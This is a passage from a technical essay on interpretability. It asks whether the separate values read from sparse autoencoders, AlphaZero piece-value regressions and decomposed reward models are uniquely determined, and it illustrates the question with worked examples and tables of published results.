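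Their proof uses a dictionary whose directions all lie in a space of only k dimensions. With k = 2, we can take d₁ and d₂ from the earlier example and add the directions of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), scaled to length 1. The vector (3, 3) equals 3d₁ + 3d₂, and it also equals the sum of the two new directions, each multiplied by 2.24, so the two codes have no active feature in common. Such a dictionary is contrived, and Nelson and colleagues describe the problem as well known in sparse coding. Because of this problem, they measure the codes separately in their experiments.

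A standard way to rule out this ambiguity is the restricted isometry property, which requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖².

A smaller δ means the directions are closer to perpendicular. For d₂ and d₃, δ is their cosine, 0.8. Moving one unit of activation from d₂ to d₃ changes h by only 0.63, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular directions, so a fairly small reconstruction error could hide the move.

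Checking every possible combination of features is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues define an approximate version of the condition that applies only to combinations formed by pooling the active features of two actual inputs. They prove that if two SAEs satisfy it and both reconstruct every h accurately, their directions and codes are nearly the same up to order and sign. The difference vanishes as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The theorem also requires the features to occur in sufficiently varied combinations and amounts. When the researchers later checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their assumption about varied amounts was too weak and strengthened it.

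They then changed the TopK SAE in three steps. The first lets activations be negative, so one direction can represent both a quality and its opposite. The second adds a penalty for violating the approximate isometry condition. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code five times. The table shows how much the sets of active features overlapped between runs, where 1 means identical sets. The artificial data come from a known dictionary of random directions, and DINOv2 is an image model.

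| SAE | Overlap, artificial data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Overlap, DINOv2 | Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| With negative activations | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.177 | 0.235 |
| With isometry penalty added | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.179 | 0.237 |
| With five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.148 | 0.191 |

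On artificial data, the full method recovers almost the same codes every time. Part of that gain came from how the data were made, because the true activations could be negative and an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent a negative amount with a single feature. On real activations, no version improved both stability and reconstruction. Allowing negative activations helped most on Pythia, where adding the isometry penalty then reversed some of the gain. The five-step encoder reconstructed the vectors best but was the least stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution, but also note that their SAEs may be too small for the data.

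### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even if every training run gave the same directions and codes, an SAE for one layer would still be trained only on the vectors h, not on what the rest of the network does with them. Some interpretability researchers therefore distinguish features of the activations, which describe patterns in h compactly, from features of the model, which are the quantities the model uses in its later computations.

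An SAE's features can differ from the directions the network uses when properties occur together. Suppose an answer is either polite or blunt and either French or English, and that the network stores tone and language along separate directions. An SAE can use one feature for tone and one for language, with two active at a time. It can also use one feature for each of the four combinations, with one active at a time, which is sparser. If the score adds 2 for politeness and 1 for French, the combined features have weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A reader would then see a separate value for polite French answers instead of the sum of a value for politeness and a value for French.

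Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem excludes the combined dictionary only if the amount of each property can vary freely. The representations of a slightly polite French answer and a very polite one point in different directions, so one combined feature can't describe both. But if tone and language are each either on or off, the combined features fit perfectly. The objection is therefore strongest for properties that don't come in degrees.

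A network may also use very little of what its activations contain. Suppose ten ReLU units together approximate x², and the next layer uses only the weighted sum that gives this approximation. Training an SAE on the ten activations does not specifically favor finding that direction. The final vector of a reward model is an extreme case, since only its component along w affects the score. Most of the features in a dictionary that describes the whole vector well may represent differences that don't affect the score.

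Finding many directions in a network that each stand for one understandable thing doesn't show that everything the network does works this way. Some quantities may be like the counter in a computer program, which has a clear role in the calculation but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. It is also unclear what counts as one thing, since "dog" could be a single concept or a family of breeds. A chess program that compares many lines of play might consistently favour active pieces without storing a preference for them anywhere.

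Defenders of SAEs reply that a description can be useful without matching the network's own divisions. If a dictionary has separate features for polite French and polite English answers, we can still work out the effect of politeness by comparing each with its blunt counterpart. A biologist can correctly describe an animal by its organs or by its cells. On this view, the right dictionary depends on whether someone wants to monitor a topic, find an error or predict the effect of a change.

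This is a good defence of SAEs as tools, but it weakens the case for reading separate values off the representation. The network's original coordinates also contain everything in h, with no reconstruction error, so containing the right information isn't enough to make a dictionary's features the network's own. If several dictionaries are acceptable for different purposes, the number of values and their weights depend on the purpose. Critics who want the model's own features look for evidence in later layers, or decompose the weights instead of the activations.

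### What a stable feature would license

A feature that appeared across seeds, dictionary sizes and collections of text would be a reproducible property of the network's activations on those inputs. Different researchers could refer to the same direction d, and it would be a sensible place to intervene. With a linear readout, w·d would also be the exact rate at which the score rises as h moves along d.

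It would not follow that this number is what the network assigns to the property named in the feature's description. Peng and colleagues point out an ambiguity that arises when one feature is active only if another is. Suppose that apologies occur only in polite answers, and that politeness has direction p and weight 1 while apology has direction q and weight 0.5. An answer with 2 units of politeness and 1 of apology has the vector

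2p + q = 3p + (q − p).

On the right, the apology feature has the direction q − p instead of q, and its weight is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The contributions to the score are 2 + 0.5 in the first description and 3 − 0.5 in the second. If we redescribe every answer this way, both features are active on the same answers as before, so two researchers could agree about which answers contain an apology but disagree about whether an apology raises the score.

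The TopK SAE objective doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions, because both have two active features and the same reconstruction. If p and q are perpendicular and we scale q − p to length 1, the total activation is 3 in the first description and about 4.4 in the second, so the L1 penalty in a ReLU SAE favours the first. If these were the only options, we could conclude from every run that the network rewards apologies. The runs would agree because of the penalty, even though the network computes the same score under either description.

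## What did the piece values read from AlphaZero depend on?

Analysts can start from quantities that people already use, rather than learning features from the activations as an SAE does, and test how well a weighted sum of those quantities predicts a network's score. Chess suits this method because players have long valued a knight or a bishop at three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. AlphaZero never saw a human game in training, so if a fit to its scores gives similar numbers, AlphaZero can't have got them by imitating people.

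### Two fits that are easy to confuse

McGrath and colleagues fitted AlphaZero's value output v with the formula

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b).

Here c lists five differences: the current player's pawns minus the opponent's, and the same for knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number into the range from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They fitted the weights w and the constant b on 100,000 positions from human games and held back 30,000 others for testing. They repeated the fit on copies of the network saved during its million training steps. The weights approached the conventional values after about 128,000 steps.

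An earlier study, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), gives exact values. It fitted the same formula to the results of 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself. Divided by the pawn's weight, the values were 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) describes these values as derived from AlphaZero's predicted outcomes, but the fit used only the actual results.

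The two targets are related because training pushes v towards the average result. But v also contains the network's errors, and the results also depend on AlphaZero's search and on mistakes later in the game. The figure of 3.33 therefore describes a collection of games and is only indirect evidence about the value network.

### The choices behind the weights

The list has only five counts, so anything else that affects the score must end up in the weights or the error. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, fitted a similar formula to the results of human games on Lichess. When he added terms for passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop from promoting, the weight of an ordinary pawn fell while the weights of knights and bishops stayed the same, so a knight was worth more pawns. Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *On The Value of Chess Squares*, give each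 piece a different value on each square, so a knight has no single weight.

McGrath and colleagues used tanh because AlphaZero's value head ends with it. The formula is therefore additive inside the tanh, but its output is not additive and would fail the mixed-difference test. Suppose a pawn's weight inside the tanh is 0.2 and the other pieces' weights follow the ratios that Tomašev and colleagues found. From a level position, an extra pawn raises the output to 0.20, an extra rook to 0.81 and an extra queen to 0.96. Measured by the output, the rook is worth 4.1 pawns and the queen only 4.8.

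Tang and colleagues found a similar compression when they removed pieces from grandmaster positions and recorded how the evaluation by Stockfish 17, a leading chess engine, changed. By this measure, a queen was worth 5.14 pawns. They suggest the compression occurs because Stockfish now ties its scale to the chances of winning, which change little once a player is far behind.

The piece weights also depended on how the fit measured error. McGrath and colleagues minimised the average absolute error (the L1 loss) because they found that squared error (the L2 loss) systematically underestimated the weights. This could happen, for example, if a player is a rook ahead in ten positions, and v is 0.8 in nine of them but −0.8 in the tenth, where the player is about to be checkmated. The absolute error is smallest at the median, 0.8, and the squared error is smallest at the mean, 0.64. Undoing the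 tanh gives the rook a weight of 1.10 from the median and 0.76 from the mean.

Both numbers are correct summaries, one of the typical position and one of the average. Calling the second an underestimate assumes a standard to compare it with. If that standard was the conventional piece values, agreement with them is weaker evidence than it looks. Tomašev and colleagues used squared error, which suits game results better than absolute error. When neither player wins more than half of the games, the median result is a draw, so minimising absolute error could hide a real material advantage.

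Finally, McGrath and colleagues kept only positions in which at least one count differed between the players. When all the counts are equal, the formula predicts tanh(b) whatever the weights are, so these positions give no direct information about the pieces' values. Removing positions in the middle of an exchange can matter more. If White has just taken a knight and Black is about to take back, White's lead in the count will last one move. When Pav dropped positions in which the next move was a capture, the knight's weight rose from 147 to 195 and the queen's from 479 to 650, on a scale based on players' ratings. The pawn's weight rose less, so the ratios between the weights changed too.

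| Source of the values, in pawns | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues: AlphaZero's results, normal rules | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Pav: human results, all positions | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| Pav: human results, no capture on the next move | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 9.6 |
| Tang and colleagues: change in Stockfish's evaluation when a piece is removed | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

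All four rows put the pieces in the same order, with the bishop slightly above the knight. The values themselves vary much more, especially the queen's.

### A bishop worth 3.33 or 0.28

Even after an analyst has settled all these choices, the coefficients still depend on how the list is written. Let N and B be the differences in knights and bishops. Their part of the sum, in pawns, is

3.05N + 3.33B = 3.05(N + B) + 0.28B.

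The right-hand side uses the number of minor pieces (knights and bishops together) and the number of bishops. This reduces the bishop's coefficient from 3.33 to 0.28 without changing any prediction. We could also write 3.33(N + B) − 0.28N, which gives the knight a negative coefficient.

As with accuracy and brevity, the coefficient depends on what stays fixed. An extra bishop adds 3.33 if the number of knights is fixed, but 0.28 if the number of minor pieces is fixed, because the bishop then replaces a knight. The table shows the effect of three changes in material under both descriptions, in pawns and before applying tanh.

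| Change | With N and B | With N + B and B |
|---|---|---|
| Win a bishop | 3.33 | 3.05 + 0.28 = 3.33 |
| Exchange a knight for a bishop | −3.05 + 3.33 = 0.28 | 0 + 0.28 = 0.28 |
| Give a knight and a bishop for a rook and a pawn | −3.05 − 3.33 + 6.63 = 0.25 | −6.10 − 0.28 + 6.63 = 0.25 |

Refitting the formula with the new list would not help to choose between the two lists. It would return exactly the converted coefficients, because both lists can express the same functions and the error depends only on the predictions. But a penalty on the size of the coefficients, like the one McGrath and colleagues used in their probes, would favour the second list, whose coefficients add up to 3.33 instead of 6.38.

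The rewriting therefore does not change the fitted function, its accuracy on the held-out positions, or the predicted effect of any trade, but it can change individual coefficients. "A bishop is worth 3.33 pawns" is a definite claim only if we add that all the other piece counts stay fixed, which makes it a claim about a particular change in material.

### The case for counting pieces

Most players would still say that N and B are more natural than N + B and B, and they have good reasons. The rules define the piece types. A capture removes exactly one piece, so it changes one count by one, whereas capturing a bishop changes both N + B and B. AlphaZero's input also has a separate 8 × 8 grid for each side's pieces of each type, so every count is a simple sum over part of the input.

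Work on a similar network supports this for the early layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a sparse method related to SAEs to break up the computations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source network. In the first layer they found one feature for the opponent's knights and another for the player's own pawns. In their sample, each feature was active on exactly the squares that held those pieces.

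But the score comes from the other end of the network, where the natural unit may be a total. Lin and colleagues found features in a much later layer that tend to be active when the network rates the whole position very high or very low. In AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues found that the conventional material difference, T = P + 3N + 3B + 5R + 9Q, became easier to read from the layers with training and depth. (P, R and Q are the differences in pawns, rooks and queens.) If we include T in the list in place of P, the fitted sum becomes

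T + 0.05N + 0.33B + 0.63R + 0.5Q.

Each piece now has a coefficient of less than one pawn, which measures how far its value departs from the textbook value. We can't determine from the rules of chess whether AlphaZero's later layers use separate counts or a total with some corrections.

A piece count is also hard to change on its own. Removing a bishop opens lines, leaves pawns unprotected and changes where the other pieces can go. Tang and colleagues trained a network to predict the effect of removing a piece, and the predicted value of a black bishop on the same square was 4.5 pawns in one position and 9.5 in another. AlphaZero's network also takes the positions of the pieces as input, so the five-count formula can only approximate its score.

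Some methods give each piece in a position its own share of the score. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, removes pieces in many combinations and credits each piece with its average effect. In one position, a trapped black rook gets 0.32 and an active white rook 0.56. The shares add up exactly to the difference between the engine's score and an even score, but the method guarantees this for any engine. If the score were 1 when two particular pieces were both present and 0 otherwise, each would get ½, although neither adds anything without the other. Spinnato also warns that a piece's share is not the effect of removing it from the actual position.

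### Concepts that overlap

McGrath and colleagues made a second fit with six concepts from the handwritten evaluation function of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each concept by its standard deviation, so each weight shows the effect of a typical variation in that concept across their positions. Material began to matter after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility after 32,000 or more. Space began to matter late and had a comparatively low weight. Imbalance had a small negative weight.

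The order has some independent support. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero. He judged that the version after 32,000 training steps had a solid grasp of material, and that the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

The individual weights are harder to interpret because the concepts overlap. Material and imbalance both depend on which pieces are on the board, and imbalance includes a bonus for having two bishops. Imbalance has a negative weight, so a higher imbalance score slightly lowers the prediction when the other five concepts stay the same. AlphaZero may still evaluate having two bishops favorably, because part of their value may already be included in material or mobility. Mobility, threats and king safety also overlap because they all depend on which squares or pieces are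 under attack.

McGrath and colleagues warn that the network may contain something that accompanies a human concept rather than the concept itself, and that tests on new positions can't distinguish the two if they still occur together. Changing the position to separate them may be impossible. In their example, a queen stands between an enemy piece and its own king, so moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check. Changing the activations directly could push the network into states it never normally reaches.

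They also call the choice of Stockfish's concepts arbitrary, since another engine or another version would define them differently. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) still takes its concepts for a newer chess network from Stockfish 8, although Stockfish made a neural network its main evaluation in 2020. A concept that is easy to find also may not matter much to the score. Pálsson (2024), in *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, reports only a moderate correlation between the probing results for a concept and the concept's importance.

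### A sum made entirely of means

Even if piece counts were the right coordinates and the formula matched AlphaZero's score perfectly, the earlier point about material would apply to every term in the formula. AlphaZero's training, like a reward model's, gave a target only for the total. It adjusted the value head to reduce (z − v)², where z is the result of the game and v is the value head's output, and this loss has no term for any piece. Every term in an additive value function can therefore be a means to something outside the sum.

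The piece values change with the rules, as we would expect of means. Tomašev and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero for each of nine variants of chess. When pawns could always advance two squares at a time, a knight was worth 2.25 pawns instead of 3.05, and when pawns could also move sideways, it was worth 1.8. Much of this drop presumably occurs because pawns, the unit of measurement, become more useful under these rules. The change is more striking in Pav's results for Antichess, where the pieces have negative values because a player wins by getting rid of all of them.

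Another variant allowed players to capture their own pieces. AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen, mostly for no purpose and in positions it was already winning. Its training offered no reward for winning quickly or with more pieces left, so keeping the queen had no value once the win was safe. Yet the fitted formula, with a pawn's weight of 0.2, predicts that a player who is 15 pawns ahead and gives up a queen will see the expected result drop from 0.995 to 0.80. The queen's weight of 9.5 summarises positions in which a queen usually affects the result, so it doesn't apply when the game is already won without it.

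Some of a piece's weight may not reflect its usefulness. Pav points out that stronger players tend to win both material and games, so an extra knight is partly a sign of a stronger player. He includes the players' ratings in the regression to correct for this. In self-play the opponents are equally strong, but a player with better-placed pieces can win a piece and then the game, and would often have won the game anyway. Part of the piece's weight then comes from the better position. The weight still helps to predict the result, but it overstates how much a player would gain from being given an extra knight.

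## Do the separate values found inside reward models belong to the models?

The formula with five piece counts only approximates AlphaZero's score, but a reward model ends in an exact weighted sum, V = w·h. The vector h usually comes from the last layer of a language model that has processed the prompt and the answer together. Raters supply the training data by choosing one answer from each pair. If z is the chosen answer's vector minus the rejected one's, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of

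P = 1/(1 + exp(−w·z)).

Training adjusts w, and usually the layers that produce h, to make these probabilities high. Only the total w·z enters the formula, so the comparisons contain no information about how to divide it into parts. Separate values have to come from something else, such as the way answers vary, a sparse dictionary or human ratings.

### Principal directions of answer pairs

Luo and colleagues get the parts from the way paired answers differ. For their Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs), they ran a collection of 550,000 preference pairs through a fixed network and recorded z for each pair. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the matrix

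Σ = the average of zzᵀ.

The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the answers in a pair differ along them. Gemma-2B has 2,048 of these directions. Each direction wᵢ can serve as a readout that gives an answer the score wᵢ·h. Luo and colleagues interpret each direction as a distinct human preference.

But the directions do not depend on which answers the raters preferred. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so raters with exactly opposite tastes would have produced the same directions. Luo and colleagues note that PCA leaves the sign of each direction open, so both wᵢ and −wᵢ are candidates. Preferences may still influence the directions indirectly, because the fixed network in the main experiments was itself a reward model, and its earlier training had shaped h.

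Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that links principal directions to preferences. They assume that z averages to zero and approximate the training objective, the average of log P, for small values of w·z. To second order,

log P ≈ −log 2 + (w·z)/2 − (w·z)²/8.

Averaging over the pairs removes the middle term and leaves −log 2 − wᵀΣw/8. If w has length 1, this is largest along the direction in which the answers differ least, which is the last principal direction, not the first. The published derivation leaves one constant unspecified and works only if that constant is positive, but it is −1/4. Luo and colleagues call the link approximate, and their method has to be justified by its results.

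### The humour direction

The most striking result is for humour. Luo and colleagues tested the 100 leading directions on five sets of pairs from Reasonable Preference Reversal, a benchmark for preferences that depend on context. Each set covers one quality and has over 80 pairs. For comparison, they trained a single ordinary readout on the same network. The table shows the share of pairs each method ranked correctly with a reward model built on Gemma-2B.

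| Quality | Single readout | Best of 100 principal directions | Random directions, adapted | Principal directions, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.907 | 0.975 |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 0.713 | 0.789 |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 0.782 | 0.871 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.953 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.907 |

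The third column shows the accuracy of the best of 100 directions for each quality, chosen on the same pairs used to measure that accuracy. If all 100 directions were no better than chance on 84 pairs, we would still expect the best one to get about 64% right. Luck could therefore explain the small gain for linguistic creativity, but not the accuracy of 0.964 for humour.

Coin flips may be too weak a comparison, though, because the pairs in one set may all differ in much the same way. If the funnier answer is usually also the more informal one, for example, any direction that happens to track informality would get most of the humour pairs right.

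The last two columns give a better comparison. For these, Luo and colleagues took 100 directions, weighted each by how well it fitted five labelled pairs from the set, and used the weighted sum as a new readout. On humour, random directions gave about three-quarters of the improvement that the principal directions gave over the single readout. Much of the improvement therefore requires only varied directions and five labelled pairs. The principal directions had a clearer advantage with a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, averaging 0.931 over the five qualities, compared with 0.844 for the single readout and 0.823 or 0.875 for random directions, depending on how the researchers drew them.

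The directions do not match the qualities one to one. On Gemma-2B, the direction that did best on humour also tied for best on user-friendliness, and another did best on both storytelling and creativity. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the method as splitting the reward into "d interpretable components", one for each dimension of h. Luo and colleagues are more cautious, saying that they did not examine each direction by hand and leaving open whether the last 100 capture mostly noise.

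Even a perfect humour direction would show only that h contains information about humour. A readout w gives direction wᵢ the weight w·wᵢ, which may be small or negative. The single readout ranked only 69% of the humour pairs correctly, so its score depends on much besides this direction.

### Changing the units of one feature

PCA solves part of the basis problem. If we rotate h, the principal directions rotate with it, so they don't depend on the arbitrary axes of a reward model's final vector, though they still depend on the units of its coordinates.

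Suppose the differences in accuracy a and brevity b between paired answers have the covariance matrix [2, 1; 1, 2]. PCA then returns s = a + b as the leading component and d = a − b as the second. In terms of these components, V = 3a + b becomes 2s + d.

Now replace b with b′ = 3b and divide its readout weight by three. The score is V = 3a + b′/3, which is the same as before for every answer. But the covariance matrix is now [2, 3; 3, 18]. Its largest eigenvalue is 10 + √73, or about 18.54, and the eigenvector is proportional to (3, 16.54), or about (1, 5.51). The leading direction therefore measures

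a + 5.51b′ = a + 16.5b.

In the original features, its weights have gone from 1 to 1 to about 1 to 16.5. The other direction measures 5.51a − b′, which is 5.51a − 3b, and the score becomes

V = 0.154(a + 16.5b) + 0.516(5.51a − 3b).

The table splits the scores of two answers from the earlier example.

| Answer | Units of b | From the leading direction | From the other direction | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
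| a = 2, b = 1 | Original | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| a = 2, b = 1 | Tripled | 2.86 | 4.14 | 7 |
| a = 1, b = 3 | Original | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| a = 1, b = 3 | Tripled | 7.80 | −1.80 | 6 |

The first answer gets most of its score from the leading direction in the original units, but from the other direction after the units change.

We could make the same change in a real reward model. Llama and Gemma models multiply each coordinate of the final vector by a learned number just before the readout, so we can triple one of these numbers and divide the matching readout weight by three. This changes the principal directions but leaves every score the same.

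Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation before the analysis would undo the tripling, but the result would then depend on the choice of axes, because rotating them changes the standard deviations. Whitening the differences would remove both problems, but every direction would then have the same variance, so PCA could not rank them.

The principal directions also depend on the choice of pairs. When the paired answers in a dataset differ mostly in length, a leading direction will track length even if w gives length no weight. The directions therefore describe a network, a set of units and a dataset together.

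### Sparse features inside the scoring model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the parts into the reward model. Their method, SARM, starts with a TopK sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of a language model, using only the last token of each sequence. They then discard all the later layers and attach the SAE's encoder to the middle layer, followed by a linear readout:

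V = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …,

where c lists the activations of the features. Training on preference pairs adjusts the readout and the remaining layers of the language model, while the encoder stays fixed. In the version built on Llama-3-8B, each answer activates at most 192 of 65,536 features.

This makes the sum exact. SARM computes its score from the features alone, whereas applying an SAE to an existing reward model leaves part of the score in the reconstruction error. The features are also in a privileged basis, because SARM keeps only the largest activations, and mixing the features before that step would change the result. Rescaling one feature would change which activations are largest, so the features' relative units are not arbitrary either, unlike those in an ordinary linear readout.

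The features therefore belong to SARM in a way that principal directions do not belong to an ordinary reward model. Their names are less certain, because Zhang and colleagues got them by collecting text that activated each feature and having GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, describe it. The table gives some of their examples.

| Description | Weight | One of the texts that activated the feature |
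|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | Advice on making a program modular |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | Advice to live frugally and use aliases |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | An offer of stolen credit card details |

Inviting further questions is a polite way to end an answer and has little to do with ethics, so the positive weight on "ethical considerations" may partly reward a common closing phrase.

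Zhang and colleagues report that SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a strong conventional model. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size reduced SARM's score to 68.4, so the SAE's training helps to predict preferences. But SAEs trained from different seeds share only some of their features, so two SARMs could rank answers about equally well with different lists of values.

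*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE more loosely. It selects 128 features that are active more often for preferred answers and 128 that are active more often for rejected ones. It then computes the inner product of h with each feature's decoder direction, rather than using the feature's activation. A small neural network turns these 256 numbers into a score.

This score is generally not a sum of one part per feature, because the small network can combine the features nonlinearly. The 256 axes are not privileged either, because the network begins by taking weighted sums. We could mix the 256 numbers with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the network's first layer, and get the same score. SparseRM therefore fixes at most the space that the chosen directions span.

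Liu and colleagues compared several inputs to the small network, using Gemma-2-9B and three sets of preference pairs about safety and truthfulness.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| SAE activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| The whole vector h | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

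Selecting the directions improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points over choosing them at random, so information about these preferences must be spread widely through h. When Liu and colleagues used the reward models to filter training data for a language model, SparseRM also led to slightly better results than the model that used all of h, such as 79.9% instead of 78.7% on SafeRLHF. They attribute this to SparseRM's directions being less sensitive to differences between the training pairs and newly generated answers. This is a practical reason to use SparseRM, but it doesn't identify separate values.

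Both methods produce a new reward model, so neither can reveal the parts of an existing one. *SteerRM* (2026) makes this point and applies ready-made SAEs to existing reward models to reduce their biases. However, the SAE features are still only one possible description of h. Beigi and colleagues call the coefficient of an SAE feature its "universal contribution" to the reward, but in the earlier example of politeness and apologies, such a coefficient changed sign when we described the same vectors with a different dictionary.

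### Ratings for named qualities

People can also choose the coordinates directly by rating answers for qualities they have named. In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of 37,000 answers for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They did this because ordinary preference data don't record why one answer is better, so a model may learn to favour longer answers even when they are less helpful.

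*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that uses ratings of this kind. Its developers took an existing reward model built on Llama-3-8B, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new linear layer to predict the ratings. A second network, the gate, uses the prompt to set the weights for combining the predicted ratings into a score. Nadaf counts 19 rated objectives in the published model.

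Unlike PCA, this procedure does not depend on the basis of h. If we multiply h by any invertible matrix, including one that triples a single coordinate, ordinary linear regression makes the same predictions. The ratings fix what each output is supposed to measure, and ArmoRM computes its score from those outputs. However, people have to do a great deal of rating. Zhang and colleagues add that ratings on several scales are more complex and subjective than simple comparisons.

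The weights are still hard to interpret. ArmoRM may give correctness a large weight for a question about medicine and a small one for a request for a poem, so it has no single weight for correctness. The qualities also overlap. In the rating guidelines of *HelpSteer2* (2024), a later dataset, the top mark for correctness requires that no necessary details are missing, but an answer that omits them is usually less helpful too. Suppose that the helpfulness rating is a + b and the correctness rating is a. Then

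3a + b = (a + b) + 2a,

so correctness gets a weight of 2, although one more unit of accuracy raises the score by 3. The rest of the effect is included in helpfulness, just as the value of a bishop was partly included in the count of minor pieces.

Overlap also complicates the search for named qualities in an ordinary reward model. Nadaf used contrasting pairs of texts to find directions for six concepts in Skywork, which has a single readout w, and measured the cosine between each direction and w. The cosine was 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging, although a text that hedges more is usually less confident. Both directions probably partly track something more general, such as the overall quality of the writing. In the same model, the directions for four broader qualities had cosines with one another of between 0.53 and 0.92. Because such directions overlap, their alignments with w count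 some of the same content more than once and can't serve as a list of separate values.

### What weaker labels can recover

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) examines what a reward model could recover without a rating for every quality. It divides the latent factors behind an answer into spurious ones, such as those related to its length, and ones that should count. In the first theorem, the learner observes a surrogate for the bias, such as the length itself. If the distribution of the spurious factors varies enough with the surrogate, the learner can recover the other factors as a group, unmixed with the spurious ones.

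Their second theorem uses several raters instead of a surrogate. Each rater's score is a weighted sum of some of the factors. For example, one rater might respond to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, so they share factors 3 and 4. If the raters vary enough and the learner looks for sparse solutions, the shared factors can be recovered as a group. This group matches the factors that should count if every rater responds to all of them and no spurious factor influences every rater. If all the raters like long answers, length will be recovered along with the genuine values.

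Both theorems recover the group only up to an invertible transformation. If accuracy and brevity are the factors that should count, a learner could separate them from a bias towards bullet points but return s and d instead of a and b. Ng and colleagues want to train a reward model that ignores the bias, and a new readout can do that with either pair, but this isn't enough to work out how much of a score comes from accuracy.

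Differences between raters could in principle distinguish the two bases. If one rater cared only about accuracy and another only about brevity, each would need one coordinate in the basis of a and b, but two in the basis of s and d. A preference for sparse weights would then favour a and b. Without that preference, adding more linear readouts does not narrow down the basis.

### Utilities for whole outcomes

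Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, avoid the problem of choosing parts by assigning one number to each whole outcome. They study language models and not reward models, and they warn against confusing a reward model's scores with a language model's own values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one choice to the next as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

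P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

This fit uses no latent coordinates, so a change of basis can't affect it, but it also doesn't identify what makes one outcome better than another. Mazeika and colleagues compare the values of different goods by estimating the utility of N units of each. They report, for instance, that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Each of these outcomes contains only one kind of good, so the data can't show whether the utility is additive across goods. Testing that would require outcomes that combine goods, so that we could compare the four corners of a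 rectangle.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They gave a model one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict μ and σ² from its hidden states. They then tested how well the predicted utilities accounted for the model's choices. Accuracy improved with depth and model size, and in the largest models it approached that of the direct fit. They conclude that the hidden states contain representations of utility.

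This is good evidence that information about the total is easy to read from the hidden states. It gives no information about the parts, because a probe for μ finds a single direction, and the number it predicts could be written as 3a + b or as 2s + d. Like the probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero, the probe also doesn't show that the model uses this direction to choose.

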